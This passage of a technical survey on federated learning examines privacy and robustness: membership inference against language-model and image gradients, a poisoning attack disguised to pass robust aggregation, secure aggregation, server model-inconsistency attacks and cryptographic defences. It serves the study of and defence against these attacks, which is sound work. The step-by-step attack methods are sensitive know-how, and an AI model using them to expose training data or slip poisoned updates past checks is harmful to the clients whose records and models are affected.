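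Vectors in real models have hundreds or thousands of entries, and the columns of the gradient usually span a space that covers only some of the possible directions. A vector from a text outside the batch is very unlikely to lie in that space. The server therefore runs the candidate text through the model up to the layer in question to get a vector $f(x)$, then measures the distance from $f(x)$ to the closest point in the space. If the distance is almost zero, the server concludes that the text was in the batch.

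The relationship is exact only if the batch has fewer tokens than the vectors have entries, and no more tokens than the layer has outputs. Otherwise, the space can become too large to exclude other texts, or the gradient can lose information about individual tokens, so long texts and large batches weaken the attack.

Deng and colleagues tested the attack on four models, ranging from BERT-Base to Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion weights. Thirty clients trained small added modules called adapters while the rest of the model stayed fixed, and each uploaded the gradient for a batch of 16 texts. The AUC was 1.0 for all four models on two collections of short sentences. It was 0.88 to 0.94 on short business reviews, which vary more in length, and 0.73 to 0.87 on long film reviews.

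On one of the short-sentence collections, the AUC for Qwen stayed at 1.0 with batches of up to 64 texts. With 1,024 texts, it fell to 0.64 for the adapter but was still 0.96 for LoRA, another common way of training a small part of a model. The number of clients made little difference because the attack doesn't use the other clients' updates. The stage of training didn't matter either, as the AUC against BERT-Base on short sentences was 1.0 after both the first pass through the data and the 400th.

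These experiments show that keeping most of a language model fixed doesn't protect the texts that clients use to train the rest. But each measurement used only 100 members and 100 non-members. Even if the server mislabels none of the 100 non-members as members, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 3%, so the results can't show how the attack performs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

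The clients also uploaded the gradient for a single batch, and the server only had to decide whether a text was in that batch. In federated averaging, a client usually trains on many batches before uploading an update. The update then combines the tokens from all of them, and the vectors can change during training. The results for large batches suggest that this would weaken the attack, but how much would depend on the amount of data and the layer.

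### What clients can do before they upload

A client can make its own updates less revealing. Zhu and colleagues tested several methods against FedMIA:

- adding noise to the update
- sending only part of it
- blending pairs of training examples
- selecting which examples to train on
- training on randomly altered copies of the images

Each method received a score that is higher when the client can have both an accurate model and a low risk of attack.

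With ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, noise and partial updates both scored 0.30 against the cosine version of FedMIA, while altered images scored 0.57. The score combines accuracy and privacy, so altered images may have scored higher partly because they improve the classifier. Combining altered images with data selection also scored 0.57, but Zhu and colleagues found that even this combination left some leakage unless accuracy was reduced. With AlexNet, all the methods scored between 0.26 and 0.34.

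The paper's discussion of these results wrongly presents the high scores for the loss version of FedMIA as evidence of a strong attack, when a high score means that the defence worked well. The scores do show that the cosine version of FedMIA worked better against noise and partial updates than the earlier attacks on both classifiers. Against blended examples, it did best on AlexNet, but the earlier cosine attack did better on ResNet18.

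Deng and colleagues tested noise and partial updates as defences against ProjRes, using BERT-Base on short sentences. The table gives results for batches of 16 texts. Without a defence, the attack's AUC was 1.0 and the model's accuracy was about 91%.

| Defence | AUC of the attack | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise with standard deviation 0.01 | 0.86 | 7.1 points |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.52 | 40.1 points |
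| Sending only the largest 30% of the gradient | 0.69 | 0.5 points |
| Sending only the largest 10% | 0.55 | 1.8 points |
| Sending only the largest 1% | 0.54 | 3.6 points |

This table contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the attack remains effective under strong differential privacy. Noise at 0.1 reduced the attack to little better than guessing, but it also made the model useless, with 51% accuracy on a task with two possible answers.

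Sending only the largest tenth of the gradient's entries seems a much better trade-off, giving almost as much protection for a loss of less than two points. But the protection depends on the batch size, and with one text per batch the AUC was still 0.95. Deng and colleagues also didn't adapt the attack to allow for the missing entries, which they leave to future work. A server that knew which defence the clients used might do better.

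### Malicious clients that expose other clients' data

A malicious client can combine a harmful update with membership inference. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Find a Scapegoat*, developed such an attack and called it FedPoisonMIA. It is a form of gradient ascent with a disguise to get past robust aggregation:

1. The malicious client takes the records it wants to test, gives them wrong labels, and computes a gradient $g_{\text{attack}}$ from them.
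2. It computes another gradient, $g_{\text{mask}}$, from correctly labelled records of its own.
3. It uploads $\alpha g_{\text{attack}} + g_{\text{mask}}$. It chooses the masking records and the factor $\alpha$ to make the angle between this update and the honest ones as large as possible, without exceeding the largest angle between any two honest updates.
4. It checks whether the next global model labels the target records correctly. If so, it concludes that an honest client has them, because that client's training has corrected the damage.

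The third step exploits the differences among honest updates, as a stealthy backdoor does. A robust aggregation rule may keep the malicious update and discard an honest one, and this discarded update is the "scapegoat" in the paper's title.

In the main experiments, one of ten clients was malicious and could see the honest clients' updates. The table gives the share of correct answers for IID and then non-IID data. STL10 contains photographs, and FER2013 pictures of facial expressions.

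| Dataset | Plain averaging | Median | Trimmed mean | Angle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital records | 90%, 90% | 91%, 93% | 88%, 89% | 80%, 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91%, 79% | 75%, 66% | 86%, 80% | 71%, 65% |
| STL10 | 90%, 82% | 86%, 78% | 83%, 85% | 83%, 77% |
| FER2013 | 93%, 95% | 82%, 77% | 94%, 91% | 79%, 81% |

With plain averaging, a passive client that only checked whether the model labelled a record correctly was right about whether the record was used in training 57% to 64% of the time. The median reduced the attack's success on the image datasets but slightly increased it on the hospital records. Multi-Krum didn't prevent the attack either. On the hospital records, the attacker was right 89% of the time with IID data and 91% with non-IID data.

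These figures overstate what a real attacker could achieve. Mo and colleagues report accuracy from the attack's best round, which an attacker would have no obvious way to identify. They also tested a weaker attacker who controlled ten of 50 clients and saw only those clients' updates. With plain averaging on the hospital records, this attacker was right 84% of the time with IID data and 86% with non-IID data. With one malicious client, accuracy fell as the number of clients rose from 8 to 30. Each test used 300 target records, too few to measure performance at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

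The angle filter is Mo and colleagues' own defence. The server measures the angle between every pair of updates, discards those with the largest average angle to the others, and averages the rest. The filter gave the lowest attack accuracy in most of the main tests, but the attacker was still right at least 65% of the time. Mo and colleagues also designed an attack to evade the filter, but it did worse than FedPoisonMIA on the hospital records, so it wasn't a demanding test of the defence. Their theorem bounds how far the average of the remaining angles can be from its expected value, but it doesn't limit what an attacker can infer about a record.

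The filter also requires the server to read every client's update, which is all an honest-but-curious server needs to run FedMIA. Zhu and colleagues note that secure aggregation would block FedMIA by hiding the individual updates. Secure aggregation would also prevent the server from measuring the angles between updates. A malicious client could still upload mislabelled gradients and check the next global model.

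## What does secure aggregation hide, and why does it obstruct robust aggregation?

Federated averaging uses only the sum of the clients' updates, so secure aggregation can give the server that sum and hide the individual updates. At Google, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues designed one of the most influential versions, described in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017). They designed it for phones, which have slow connections, can't contact one another directly and often drop out in the middle of a round.

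### Masks that cancel

Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, that the server doesn't know. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the mask cancels when the server adds up the messages. Put the clients in a fixed order, and let $s_{u,v}$ be the mask that clients $u$ and $v$ share. Client $u$ then turns its update $x_u$ into the message

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

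where "mod $R$" means that the numbers wrap around, as on a clock with $R$ hours.

Suppose $R = 100$ and three clients, A, B and C, have updates of 3, 5 and 4. A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 75, and B and C share 20.

| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +40, +75 | 118, which wraps to 18 |
| B | 5 | −40, +20 | −15, which wraps to 85 |
| C | 4 | −75, −20 | −91, which wraps to 9 |

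The messages add up to 112, which wraps to 12, the sum of 3, 5 and 4. A's message of 18 reveals nothing by itself, because random masks could have turned any update into 18. If B gives its masks to the server, the mask that A shares with C still hides A's update. The server can, however, subtract B's update of 5 from the total and learn that A's and C's updates add up to 7. If C also colludes with the server, the server can work out A's update.

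A real update has one number for each weight, and exchanging a separate mask for every weight with every other client would take far too much data. Each pair of clients instead uses Diffie–Hellman key agreement to agree on a short seed, which both expand into a full set of masks with the same pseudorandom generator. Each client publishes one key and keeps another private. Both clients in a pair get the same seed by combining their own private key with the other's public key. The server passes the public keys along but can't compute the seed from them.

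### Clients that drop out

Suppose C's phone loses its connection after the clients have agreed on their masks. The server receives 18 and 85, which add up to 103 and wrap to 3, but A's and B's unmasked values add up to 8. The masks they share with C, 75 and 20, haven't cancelled, so the server has to subtract their sum, 95.

The server could ask A and B for those masks, but they might also drop out before answering. Each client therefore splits its private key among all the clients in advance, using Shamir's secret sharing. With a threshold of two, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each client gets a different point on the line. If the secret is 30 and the line rises by 12 at each step, A gets 42 and B gets 54. Together they can draw the line and find 30, but a line through A's point alone could cross the axis anywhere. Higher thresholds use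 curves, and the real scheme uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around.

Recovering C's masks can expose C's update. If C was only slow, its message of 9 may arrive after the server has recovered the masks, and the server can then add back 95 to get C's update of 4. A dishonest server could do the same by pretending that C had dropped out.

Bonawitz and colleagues solved this by adding a second, personal mask for each client, whose seed the client also splits among the others. If C's personal mask is 33, its message becomes 42. A server that has recovered C's shared masks can compute only 37, the update plus the personal mask. For clients that stay, the server recovers the personal mask instead. An honest client never releases both kinds of share for the same client.

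### Guarantees and costs

Let $t$ be the number of shares needed to recover a secret. Bonawitz and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an honest-but-curious server working with fewer than $t$ clients learns only those clients' updates and the sum of the others'.

A malicious server could tell some clients that C had dropped out and others that C had stayed, and so collect both kinds of share. To prevent this, clients in a stronger version of the protocol sign the list of remaining clients and check one another's signatures. This version also needs a public-key infrastructure, a trusted registry that links each key to a client. Without one, the server could impersonate all of a client's partners and remove every mask.

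With 1,000 clients and $t = 667$, the stronger version tolerates a malicious server that controls 333 clients, and any sum the server obtains includes updates from at least 334 honest clients. The round fails if more than 333 clients drop out.

In the cases that Bonawitz and colleagues highlight, masking multiplies each client's traffic by 1.73 for about 1,000 clients and a million weights, and by 1.98 for about 16,000 clients and 17 million weights. Dropouts add computation for the server, which has to regenerate the mask between every missing client and every remaining one. In a 2017 prototype with 1,000 clients and 100,000 weights, the server's computation took 5 seconds when no clients dropped out, 3 minutes when 10% did and 7 minutes when 30% did.

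More recently, *FLiPD* (Chandran, Önen and Schneider) reduced clients' traffic to about that of unprotected training. Each client sends a short seed to one server and its masked update to another, so the protection depends on two organisations not colluding.

### Why the server can't filter a sum

In the running example, nine honest clients send 0 and the attacker sends 20, so the sum is 20. The sum would also be 20 if ten honest clients each sent 2 because all their data favoured a higher value. A robust rule should treat these cases differently.

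| | One client sends 20, nine send 0 | Ten clients send 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum that the server sees | 20 | 20 |
| Plain average | 2 | 2 |
| Average after clipping each update at 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Median | 0 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 2 |
| Krum | 0 | 2 |

Anything the server computes from the sum alone must be the same in both columns. This excludes every rule in the table except the plain average. It also excludes any future rule that would block the attacker without also blocking the ten honest clients. The server could clip the sum itself, but that would shrink the honest clients' progress as much as it shrinks the attack. It could also ask clients to clip their own updates before masking them, but a malicious client would ignore the request.

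The masking arithmetic also allows model replacement. The modulus $R$ has to be large enough to hold the sum when all $n$ clients send the largest permitted value, or an honest sum might wrap around. One client can therefore send a value $n$ times the permitted maximum, which is the factor an attacker needs to offset the averaging over $n$ clients. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that hiding the clients' models lets an attacker submit any parameters.

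Bonawitz and colleagues knew that their protocol didn't check the updates. They expected the server to notice an obviously malformed sum and repeat the round with different clients, but acknowledged that the server might miss a client that doubled its values. Clients could prove in zero knowledge that their updates were within range, but in 2017 a single proof would have required more resources than the rest of the protocol, so they left the problem to others.

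The server also can't trace a bad contribution to the client that sent it. If it finds a backdoor in the new global model, it can discard the whole round, but it doesn't know which client to exclude from the next one. In a consortium of hospitals, this also weakens the legal deterrent, because nobody can show which member broke the contract.

Running the protocol separately in smaller groups would help a little. With two groups of five, the sums would be 20 and 0 if one client attacked, and 10 and 10 if all ten were honest. The server would then know which group contained the attacker, but each client's update would be hidden among five instead of ten. With groups of one, the server could trace the attack to a single client, but it would also see every client's update.

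How much security the server loses depends on how well filters work when it can see the updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that the loss is small, because an attacker can train its update to look normal. The 2025 benchmark only partly supports this, because FLAME worked well on IID data but much less well on non-IID data. Secure aggregation therefore removes a defence that is useful when clients' data are similar but weaker when they differ.

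### What a filter gives the server

A server that gives up secure aggregation to run a filter receives every client's update separately. Some filters compute the same quantity as a membership test. For example, if a server using FLTrust puts only one patient's record in its root dataset, each client's trust score is the cosine similarity used in the simple membership test, with negative values set to zero.

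Experiments by Nasr and colleagues give a rough idea of how much separate updates help a server infer membership. With four clients and the DenseNet image classifier, the passive server's attack was seven percentage points more accurate than that of the passive client, which saw only the global model. A client knows about as much as a server would under secure aggregation, because it can subtract one global model from the next to find the average update.

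The seven-point gap is an imperfect measure of the privacy that secure aggregation provides, because the two attackers had different tasks. The server tested each client separately, while the client tested whether any of the other three had the record. The participants' datasets also overlapped in the client's tests on these photographs, and an image held by several participants leaves a stronger trace in the average. The datasets didn't overlap in the tests on hospital and shopping records, where the gaps were 4.0 and 6.6 points. Even these gaps are uncertain, since the paper reports both 73.1% and 76.7% for what appears to be the same client attack on AlexNet.

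Average accuracy also understates the difference, because FedMIA, which identifies many members with few false alarms, can't run on a sum. An attacker who sees only a sum can't tell which hospital treated a patient, either.

### What filtering costs the model

Averaging reduces noise, so a filter that keeps fewer updates leaves more noise in the result. If 100 clients send independent and equally noisy updates, their average is a tenth as noisy as a single update. Krum outputs one client's update, so its result is ten times as noisy as the plain average. If a filter keeps half the updates and averages them, the result is only about 1.4 times as noisy.

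Filters also reject honest clients whose data are unusual. The filter in FLiPD adds up each update's distances to all the others and discards any update whose total is more than two standard deviations from the mean. Chandran and colleagues expect this to keep about 95% of the updates if the totals follow a normal distribution. With 1,000 honest clients and no attacker, the filter would then discard about 45 updates per round.

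Those 45 wouldn't be a random sample. The filter could repeatedly reject a hospital that treats a rare disease, and the model would then learn little about that hospital's patients. Krum similarly never selected the honest clients with pictures of Southwest planes. When the server reads the updates to filter them, such a client gives up its privacy and still has no influence on the model.

### What the sum still reveals

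Secure aggregation hides everything except the sum, but it does not limit what the sum reveals. In a text model with one weight per word, a non-zero entry in the sum shows that somebody in the round typed that word, but not who. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) makes the same point about medical research, where the published result can reveal that a donor took part even if nobody saw the intermediate messages. Some systems use secure aggregation without differential privacy despite this risk. One example is *FPLIER* (2026), a method for analysing biological data that searches for settings that appear safe in experiments.

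Ngo, Östman and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, measured how well a sum hides one update. They treated secure aggregation as a form of local differential privacy in which the other clients' updates serve as the noise. The server sees

$$M(x_0) = x_0 + y, \qquad y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

where $x_0$ is the target client's update and $y$ is the sum of the $n$ others. The server knows two updates, $x$ and $x'$, that the target might have sent, and has to decide which one it was.

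If there are many other clients and their updates are independent and not too long, $y$ is approximately a Gaussian vector. Let $\Sigma_y$ be its covariance matrix, which describes how much each weight of $y$ varies and how the weights vary together. How easily the server can tell the two updates apart then depends on one number:

$$\Delta = \sqrt{(x-x')^{\top}\,\Sigma_y^{-1}\,(x-x')}$$

$\Delta$ is the distance between the two candidates, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If the server makes both kinds of error equally often, its error rate is $\Phi(-\Delta/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The rate is 50% at $\Delta = 0$, 16% at $\Delta = 2$ and 0.6% at $\Delta = 5$.

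A large model makes $\Delta$ large because every weight adds a little evidence. Suppose the target sends either +1 or −1 on every weight, and each of 100 other clients independently sends +1 or −1 at random. On any one weight, the others' sum has a standard deviation of 10, so a difference of 2 is hard to detect and the server is wrong 46% of the time. The evidence from $d$ independent weights combines to give $\Delta = 2\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of other clients. With 100 weights, $\Delta$ is 2 and the error rate is 16%. With 10,000 weights, $\Delta$ is 20 and the server is practically never wrong. It would take a million other clients to bring the error rate back to 46%.

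Ngo and colleagues showed that $2\sqrt{d/n}$ is also a lower limit on $\Delta$ for the worst pair of updates, if all clients' updates have the same length limit. Models usually have far more weights than a round has clients, so the other updates can't hide every possible update well.

They tested this on the first round of federated averaging, with 60, 70 or 90 clients. The models were very small, with 210 weights for ADULT, an income dataset, and 7,850 for handwritten digits. The server simulated 25,000 client updates to estimate the noise distribution, then chose the two candidate updates that were easiest to tell apart. On ADULT, the server's false-positive and false-negative rates could both be as low as 0.5%. Both rates were even lower on the digits, and increasing the number of clients from 60 to 90 barely improved privacy.

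On ADULT, $\delta$ was still above 0.1 at $\varepsilon = 7$, which already allows an output's probability to differ by a factor of about 1,100 between neighboring inputs. Secure aggregation therefore gives no useful differential privacy guarantee in this setting.

The server in this experiment was choosing between two complete updates, which it knew in advance and which Ngo and colleagues had selected as the worst case. Despite the paper's title, it wasn't deciding whether a record was in the training data. Each ADULT client had about 300 records, and adding or removing one would usually change the update by much less than the difference between those two updates. An error rate of 0.5% corresponds to a $\Delta$ of about 5. If one record moved the update only a hundredth as far, $\Delta$ would be 0.05 and the server would be wrong 49% of the time.

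Other features of the test favoured the clients. The server saw only one round, and the clients' data were independent, which makes a sum hide more. A server that watches many rounds can compare sums with and without a particular client. If ten hospitals send a total of 20 in one round and nine of them send 18 in the next, the missing hospital's update was probably about 2. This works only if the hospitals' updates stay similar from round to round, and it is little use against phones that take part once.

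The ProjRes attack on language models may also work under secure aggregation. If 30 clients each upload the gradient for 16 texts, the sum is proportional to the gradient for one batch of 480 texts. The attack worked well on an even larger batch when the client used LoRA, but not when it trained an adapter. An attacker who sees only the summed gradients might therefore still detect that some client had a particular text, but could not tell which client.

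### When the server sends different models

All of this assumes that the server sends every client the same model. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that a malicious server can get around secure aggregation by breaking this assumption. A client's update depends on the model it receives, so the server can send one model to the target and another to everyone else, chosen so that the sum reveals information about the target alone.

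The attack works without breaking the cryptography, even if the protocol computes the sum perfectly, and adding more clients doesn't prevent it. One version tests whether a chosen picture is in the target's training batch, and it changes the models so little that clients would struggle to notice. In tests on three image collections, it was right about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128 pictures. Its errors were false alarms triggered by similar-looking pictures.

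Clients can prevent this by checking that they all received the same model. Pasquini and colleagues describe two ways to do so:

- Each client signs a short fingerprint of its model and sends it to the others through the server. Any client that finds a mismatch stops. This can add a round of communication, which is a burden for phones.
- Each pair of clients computes its masks from both their shared secret and the model they received. If A and B have the same model, A adds 40 and B subtracts 40 as before. If the models differ, A might add 40 while B subtracts 63, so the masks don't cancel and the server gets a meaningless sum. This needs no extra communication.

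Both methods need the same trusted registry of keys as the stronger version of the original protocol. Neither stops a server from sending the same harmful model to everyone. They don't suit asynchronous training, where clients work on different versions of the model by design, and Pasquini and colleagues left that case as an open problem. Having the server add noise for differential privacy doesn't help, because a malicious server can skip that step.

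### How much privacy do clients lose when the server opens their updates?

Revealing individual updates to a malicious server takes little protection away from clients if nobody checks that they all received the same model, because the server could already target any of them. But it would have to break the protocol to do that, and an auditor might catch it. If the clients do check, revealing their updates gives up real protection.

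Secure aggregation only partially protects a few hospitals training with an honest-but-curious server, because their combined model can already reveal a good deal about their records. But if the server could see each hospital's update, it could also learn which hospital held a record and run attacks like FedMIA.

With a thousand phones, the sum probably hides much more about any one record, although Ngo and colleagues' result shows that this can't be guaranteed. A phone that takes part once gives the server only one update, which is too little for attacks that average over many rounds. But ProjRes can work from a single update to a language model, so a server that sees individual updates to a keyboard model could learn what a particular person had typed.

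## Can updates be checked without being revealed?

A server needs only to confirm that each update is short enough to enforce a length limit, and it can look for outliers using only the distances between updates. Cryptography can provide this information without revealing the updates. A client can prove that its update is within a limit, clients can compute distances using fragments of one another's updates, or several servers can jointly run a whole defence on data that none of them can read.

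### Proving that an update is short

Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, added a length limit to secure aggregation. Their system uses commitments, which work like sealed envelopes: a commitment fixes a number without showing it. To commit to the change $w$ in one weight, a client takes a random mask $r$ and computes

$$c = g^{w} h^{r}$$

Here $g$ and $h$ are public elements of a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work backwards from a result to the exponents. The mask hides $w$, and the client can't find another $w$ and $r$ that give the same $c$. The server can also add numbers without opening the envelopes, because multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum:

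$$g^{w_1}h^{r_1} \cdot g^{w_2}h^{r_2} = g^{w_1+w_2}h^{r_1+r_2}$$

Each round has four steps:

1. The client clips its update to the server's bound, rounds every entry to a small integer and commits to each one. The masks come from ordinary secure aggregation.
2. It attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the committed numbers obey the bound. This convinces the server without revealing anything else about them.
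3. The server checks the proof. If it fails, the server discards the update and flags the client.
4. The server multiplies the commitments and uses the secure aggregation protocol to recover the sum of the masks. It removes the masks to get $g$ raised to the sum of the updates, then finds the sum by searching, which is feasible because the sum is small.

The client also sends $g^r$ for each mask, so the server can detect a client that used one mask in its message and a different one in the rest of the protocol. An undetected mismatch could corrupt the sum.

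The proof in step 2 uses the fact that a whole number can be written with eight binary digits exactly when it lies between 0 and 255. The client proves that it knows eight digits, each 0 or 1, that make up the committed number. RoFL uses a proof system called Bulletproofs, which combines the proofs for all the weights into one short proof.

RoFL can limit either the largest single entry of an update (the L∞ norm) or its ordinary length (the L2 norm). For the L2 norm, the client also commits to the square of each entry and proves that the squares add up to at most the square of the limit. The client must also prove that no single entry exceeds the limit, because the arithmetic wraps around and can make a large sum look small. Suppose numbers wrap at 101 and the limit is 2, so the squares may add up to at most 4. The squares of the update (10, 2) add up to 104, which wraps to 3 and would pass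 without the check on single entries.

A malicious client can therefore no longer skip the clipping, as it could under plain secure aggregation. The server learns the sum and that each accepted update obeys the bound. Individual updates stay private even if a malicious server colludes with a limited share of the clients, provided there is a trusted registry of keys. The bound protects the model only if the server follows the protocol, since the server does the checking.

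Since honest updates shrink during training, Lycklama and colleagues suggest setting the bound at 1.5 times the median length that clients report. Clients have to reveal these lengths but don't have to prove them, because a minority of dishonest clients can't move the median far. Lycklama and colleagues consider revealing the lengths a marginal loss of privacy.

### What the proofs cost

The table shows the cost of RoFL for a model with 262,000 weights.

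| | L2 bound | L∞ bound |
|---|---|---|
| Data each client sends | 75 MB (72 times plaintext) | 51 MB (48 times plaintext) |
| Client's proof time, 16 virtual processors | 157 seconds | 154 seconds |
| Client's proof time, 2 virtual processors | 514 seconds | 477 seconds |

The server needs about 20 seconds per client to check the proofs and combine the commitments. For 1,000 clients, that takes more than five hours on one machine, although the server can split the work across many machines.

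Most of the traffic comes from the commitments and the small proofs that each commitment has the right form. With the L∞ bound, these take about 195 bytes per weight instead of four. The combined range proof for the whole model takes less than two kilobytes.

With the L∞ bound, the server can save time by checking only a random sample of the weights, which it chooses after the clients have committed to their updates. If an attack has to exceed the bound on at least 0.5% of the weights, a sample of about 3,700 will miss it only once in 100 million attempts. Sampling cut the client's proof time from 154 seconds to 9 but left the traffic almost unchanged. An attack that exceeds the bound on only a few weights would probably escape detection, and Lycklama and colleagues concede that they can't rule out such an attack.

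Sampling doesn't work with the L2 bound, because a single unchecked entry can make the sum of squares wrap around. Clients can instead train fewer numbers, which a fixed random matrix expands into changes to the whole model. In a test with 48 clients and 273,000 weights, this reduced the update to 40,000 numbers. A round took 10 times as long as plain secure aggregation, compared with an estimated 106 times without the reduction. The model's accuracy was 82%, against 85% for the full L2 version.

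Later systems reduced some of this overhead. In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023) report less than 80 seconds of computation per client for an update with 250,000 entries. That is about half of RoFL's time on its faster machine, though the hardware may differ. Part of the saving comes from a more efficient way of masking updates, based on a lattice problem, as Li explains in a talk also titled *ACORN*. *Armadillo* (2025), another single-server system, can't rely only on an approximate proof, because such a proof is almost certain to reject updates well above the limit but might accept one slightly above it.

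Other designs divide the checking among more parties. EIFFeL gives part of it to the clients, but *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that EIFFeL's traffic grows with the square of the number of clients. ELSA uses two servers in separate organisations, which receive shares of each update and combine them through a joint protocol. Its checks take fewer resources than those a single server can make, but a dishonest server can undermine them. *SCIF* (Su, Bangalore and colleagues) notes that when servers are malicious, ELSA and similar systems mainly guarantee privacy and don't ensure that the inputs are valid.

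In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), clients scale their updates to a standard length and can prove that the length is right to within rounding error. This prevents an attacker from gaining influence by sending a longer update, but it requires a separate commitment for each weight, so the overhead still grows with the size of the model.

The largest model in RoFL's tests had 818,000 weights. At 195 bytes per weight, one update to a language model with 14 billion weights would take 2.7 terabytes. An update to an adapter with four million weights would take about 780 megabytes, which a hospital could send but few phone users would accept. Proofs of this kind are therefore much more practical when clients train only a small part of a large model.

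### Computing distances on shares

A length limit can't tell whether an update points in an unusual direction. Krum and similar rules can, but they need the distance between every pair of updates. BREA, an early system for this purpose, has the clients compute the distances on secret shares. Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire (2023), in *ByzSecAgg*, reduced its traffic. In outline, both systems work as follows:

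1. Each client splits its update into shares with Shamir's secret sharing and sends one share to every client. It also publishes commitments, so that the others can check their shares.
2. For every pair of updates, each client computes the squared distance between the two shares it holds and sends the result to the server.
3. The server combines the results to recover the true distances, then chooses which updates to accept.
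4. Each client adds up its shares of the accepted updates and sends the total. The server recovers the sum of those updates from the totals.

Suppose A's update is 3 and B's is 5. A hides its update as the value of the line $3 + 2x$ at $x = 0$, and B does the same with the line $5 - x$. The first of three clients receives both lines' values at $x = 1$, the second at $x = 2$ and the third at $x = 3$.

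| Client | Share of A's update | Share of B's update | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 49 |

The squared differences lie on the curve $9x^2 - 12x + 4$. At $x = 0$ the curve equals 4, which is $(3 - 5)^2$, so the server gets the right distance although no client has seen either update. The server needs three answers instead of two because squaring a line gives a parabola, which takes three points to determine. Protecting against larger groups of colluding clients requires higher-degree curves and more answers, and correcting false answers requires still more.

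In BREA, each share is as long as the update, and clients commit to every entry separately. ByzSecAgg cuts the update into $K$ pieces and hides them in a single polynomial, so each share is only $1/K$ as long. Clients must then share the pieces a second time, in a different arrangement, so that the distances between updates can be computed correctly. Its commitments also don't grow with the size of the model.

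According to the paper's formulas, ByzSecAgg can split each update into 16 pieces in a system with 100 clients and a million weights that has to withstand 20 colluding clients, 10 malicious ones and 9 dropouts.

| | BREA | ByzSecAgg |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers each client sends | 100 million | 12.5 million |
| Numbers the server sends and receives | 41 million | 4 million |
| Size of all commitments | 2 billion | 12,600 |

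Even the improved version requires each client to send 12.5 times as many numbers as it would without protection. The clients also have to exchange shares with one another, which is easier for 100 organisations than for thousands of phones.

### What the distances give away

ByzSecAgg hides the updates from the server but reveals the distance between every pair of them. The server can use these distances to see which clients have similar data and which are unusual, and can track the pattern from round to round. Distances alone don't reveal an update's direction, so they may seem harmless for membership inference.

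They are not harmless if the server controls two clients. Let $u$ be an honest hospital's update, and let $v$ be the direction in which training on a certain patient's record would move the weights. One of the server's clients submits an update of zero and the other submits $v$. The server then learns $\lVert u \rVert$ and $\lVert u - v \rVert$, and it can compute

$$u \cdot v = \frac{\lVert u \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2 - \lVert u - v \rVert^2}{2}$$

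Suppose $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$. Their squared lengths are 25 and 1, and the squared distance between them is 20, so $u \cdot v = (25 + 1 - 20)/2 = 3$. Dividing by the lengths, 5 and 1, gives a cosine of 0.6. Apart from rounding, this cosine is the score in the simple membership test, and the server gets it for every honest client at once. The server can therefore also run the cosine version of FedMIA.

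This attack doesn't break ByzSecAgg's security proof, because the paper's definition of privacy lets the server learn whatever the selection rule requires, which for a distance-based rule includes the distances. To prevent the attack, the protocol would have to hide the distances and make the selection in secret, and the server would have to be unable to pose as a client.

### Clients that compute their own weights

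ByzSFL avoids comparing clients with one another. It uses FLTrust, which weights each update by its similarity to a reference update from the server's own clean data. The clients do the calculation themselves and prove that they did it correctly. Two servers share the remaining work:

1. The first server creates the encryption keys, computes the reference update and sends it to all the clients.
2. Each client compares its update with the reference, computes its own trust score and multiplies its update by the resulting weight.
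3. It encrypts the weighted update and the score, and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated and encrypted both correctly.
4. The second server checks the proofs and adds up the encrypted values, using a type of encryption that allows addition. It can't decrypt them.
5. The first server decrypts only the two totals and divides the sum of the weighted updates by the sum of the scores.

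Neither server sees an individual update unless the two collude, in which case they could decrypt everything. The first server also must not collude with a malicious client, because it sets up the proof system, and anyone who has the secret values from that setup can forge proofs.

With 304,000 weights and two clients, a round took 166 seconds and each client sent 128 MB. Encryption took 76 seconds of that time and decryption took 78, while a client needed 8 seconds for its proof. With 19,000 weights and 128 clients, the second server spent 47 seconds checking proofs.

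Fan and colleagues state in their abstract that ByzSFL is about 100 times faster than existing solutions. They base this on a comparison with a version they built themselves, in which the server calculates the weights on fully encrypted data. On a model with 19,000 weights, that version took 3,224 seconds per round and ByzSFL took 38, a factor of 85. They also compare ByzSFL with RoFL, for which they give times of 131 and 122 seconds, the same figures that Lycklama and colleagues obtained with 48 clients on different machines. But RoFL took only 20 seconds on that model when the server checked a sample of the weights.

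ByzSFL's proof times also need independent confirmation. Lycklama and colleagues tried the same proof system and needed at least 208 seconds to prove a simple limit on 8,192 entries, while Fan and colleagues report 1.3 seconds for a more complicated statement about 19,000 entries.

ByzSFL may make FLTrust easier to attack, because every client receives the reference update and can use it to craft a backdoored update with a high trust score. Fan and colleagues argue that an arbitrary malicious update would point away from the reference and get a low weight. That is true of a careless attacker, but one who knows the reference can choose an update with any score. The proof doesn't prevent this, because it only shows that the client calculated the score correctly.

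### Running a whole defence in secret

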